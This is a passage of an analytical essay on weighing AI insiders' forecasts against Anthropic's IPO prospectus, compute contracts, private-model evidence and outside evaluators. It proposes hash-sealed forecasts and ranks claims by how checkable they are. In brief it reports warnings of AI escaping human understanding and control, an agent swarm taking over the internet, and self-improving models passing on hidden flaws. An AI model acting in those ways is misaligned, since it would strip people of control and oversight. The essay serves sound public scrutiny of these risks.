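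The wording is more informative than the length, especially when compared with Amodei's public remarks. He has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The prospectus passages that she and other reporters quote give no such figure. They say only that AI "could" pose this risk and that people inside Anthropic share the concern. In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet. The prospectus gives no date for its warning that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* quotes a similar warning that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control".

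Amodei is therefore bolder in speech than his company is in a document it can be sued over. He may be exaggerating, or the company may have played the danger down to sell shares, as Mowshowitz believes. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with its models' behaviour as ordinary ones. The two documents don't show which explanation is right, because the law discourages firm forecasts even from people who believe them.

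The prospectus and the public remarks agree, however, on AI's role in research. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", as Nolan reports. Both statements describe the present, so investors could sue if they were false. CBS News reports that Anthropic also listed recursive self-improvement among its risks, because a model that helps to build its successor could pass on hard-to-detect flaws. This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about AI building AI. But the company also cautioned, according to the L.A. Times, that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", which is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity.

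Spending is another sign of what a company believes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cited a plan at Anthropic's research institute to hold a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, arguing that laboratories don't prepare drills for problems they think are decades away. But a drill costs little, and offices hold fire drills without expecting a fire soon. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are stronger evidence because they cost far more. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, which is about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company would sign such contracts only if it expected sales to grow many times over. Very useful AI that fell well short of superintelligence might still bring in that much, so the contracts show confidence in the technology but not in a particular date.

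Some sceptics accept that the insiders are sincere. Newport writes that the more he talks to people connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, the more he believes that futurist ideas, and not just money, drive their riskier behaviour. He still thinks they are wrong, as sincere people can be. In 1894 Percival Lowell built an observatory in Arizona, largely with his own fortune, to study what he took to be canals on Mars. His belief was plainly sincere by Spence's standard, but the canals were an optical illusion.

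Emails, resignations and contracts can therefore rule out the explanation that insiders are lying, which many critics suggest. But sincere people can make the same mistake, especially when they work together and read the same internal reports.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Insiders have one advantage that Lowell lacked. Other astronomers could point their own telescopes at Mars, but few people outside frontier companies can use the companies' unreleased models, which are stronger than the ones they sell. A researcher who expects superintelligence soon might have seen something that would convince anyone, or she might have seen only a somewhat better model, and outsiders can't tell which.

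Outsiders can estimate how much an unreleased model would add to the public evidence. If a company's best private model is six months ahead of anything the public can use, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the private model is about 1.7 doublings ahead. A public horizon of 27 hours then implies a private one of about 86 hours. The private model would succeed about half the time on well-specified tasks that take a person roughly two working weeks. An insider with access to it would know something important that the public doesn't, but she would still have to extrapolate to reach superintelligence, which outsiders can also do. Private evidence could justify much more confidence only if the lead were far longer than six months or the private results no longer followed the public trend.

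METR looked for a break of that kind at Anthropic and found that progress had roughly doubled, though the public can't see most of its evidence. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged in a statement to KSL that it is hard for outside observers and policymakers to get a strong sense of how fast progress is accelerating, because most of the research happens inside frontier companies.

A company can sometimes show what a private model can do without releasing it. In the autumn the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question open since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Clark reports that the start-up's research system ran on a non-public Anthropic model. Anyone can check the proof without access to the model. This works only when the product is easier to check than to make, so a company can't support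 a claim that its private model has excellent research judgement in the same way.

A company could publish a sealed forecast instead. Cryptographers have long used a "hash", a short string of characters that a program computes from a text and that nobody can practically turn back into the text. The company could post the hash of a dated prediction about its next model, then reveal the prediction a year later, when rivals would have little to learn from it. Anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the wording hadn't changed. The company would have to number its forecasts and reveal all of them, so that it couldn't show only the successes. Insiders would then build up the kind of track record that Goldman recommends.

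### Who can check what

Until companies do something like this, a listener can at least sort insiders' claims by who can check them. The table starts with those that the most people can check.

| Kind of support | Who can check it | A claim of this kind | What others take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Anyone with the proof and a computer | An AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | How much people helped |
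| Public model | Anyone with access to the model | GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations | Whether any answers had leaked |
| Independent evaluator with access | The evaluator's staff | Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as before | The evidence that Anthropic removed |
| Company statistic | The company's staff | Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its products | How the company counted, and what it chose not to publish |
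| Personal impression | Nobody, until time has passed | Within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm able to take over the internet | Nearly everything |

The order reflects how easily someone could expose a mistake in each claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. Amodei's warning about the internet may prove correct, and a company statistic may be accurate. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic published its figure for code written by Claude three days after it confidentially filed the first draft of its prospectus. The timing is a reason to ask how the company counted, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

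Claims near the top of the table also cover less. Insiders who speak about nearly all mental work are mostly giving impressions. A listener who accepted only the top two rows would make few mistakes but learn little about what is coming, while one who gave all five rows equal weight would base their conclusion on the claims that are hardest to check.

Claims can move up the table. Amodei's warning will be easier to judge in September 2027, although the word "could" leaves room for argument about what would count as a failure. Anthropic's statistics would move up a row if independent evaluators recalculated them from the original records. In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. KSL reports that Altman also supports giving evaluators the same access as employees.

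How much this would help depends on the terms. Evaluators need a company's permission to enter, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate with the next. A rule that guaranteed access and let evaluators decide which summary figures to publish would remove the pressure to please the company. Evaluators could still keep details of training methods secret, as auditors do with a client's trade secrets.
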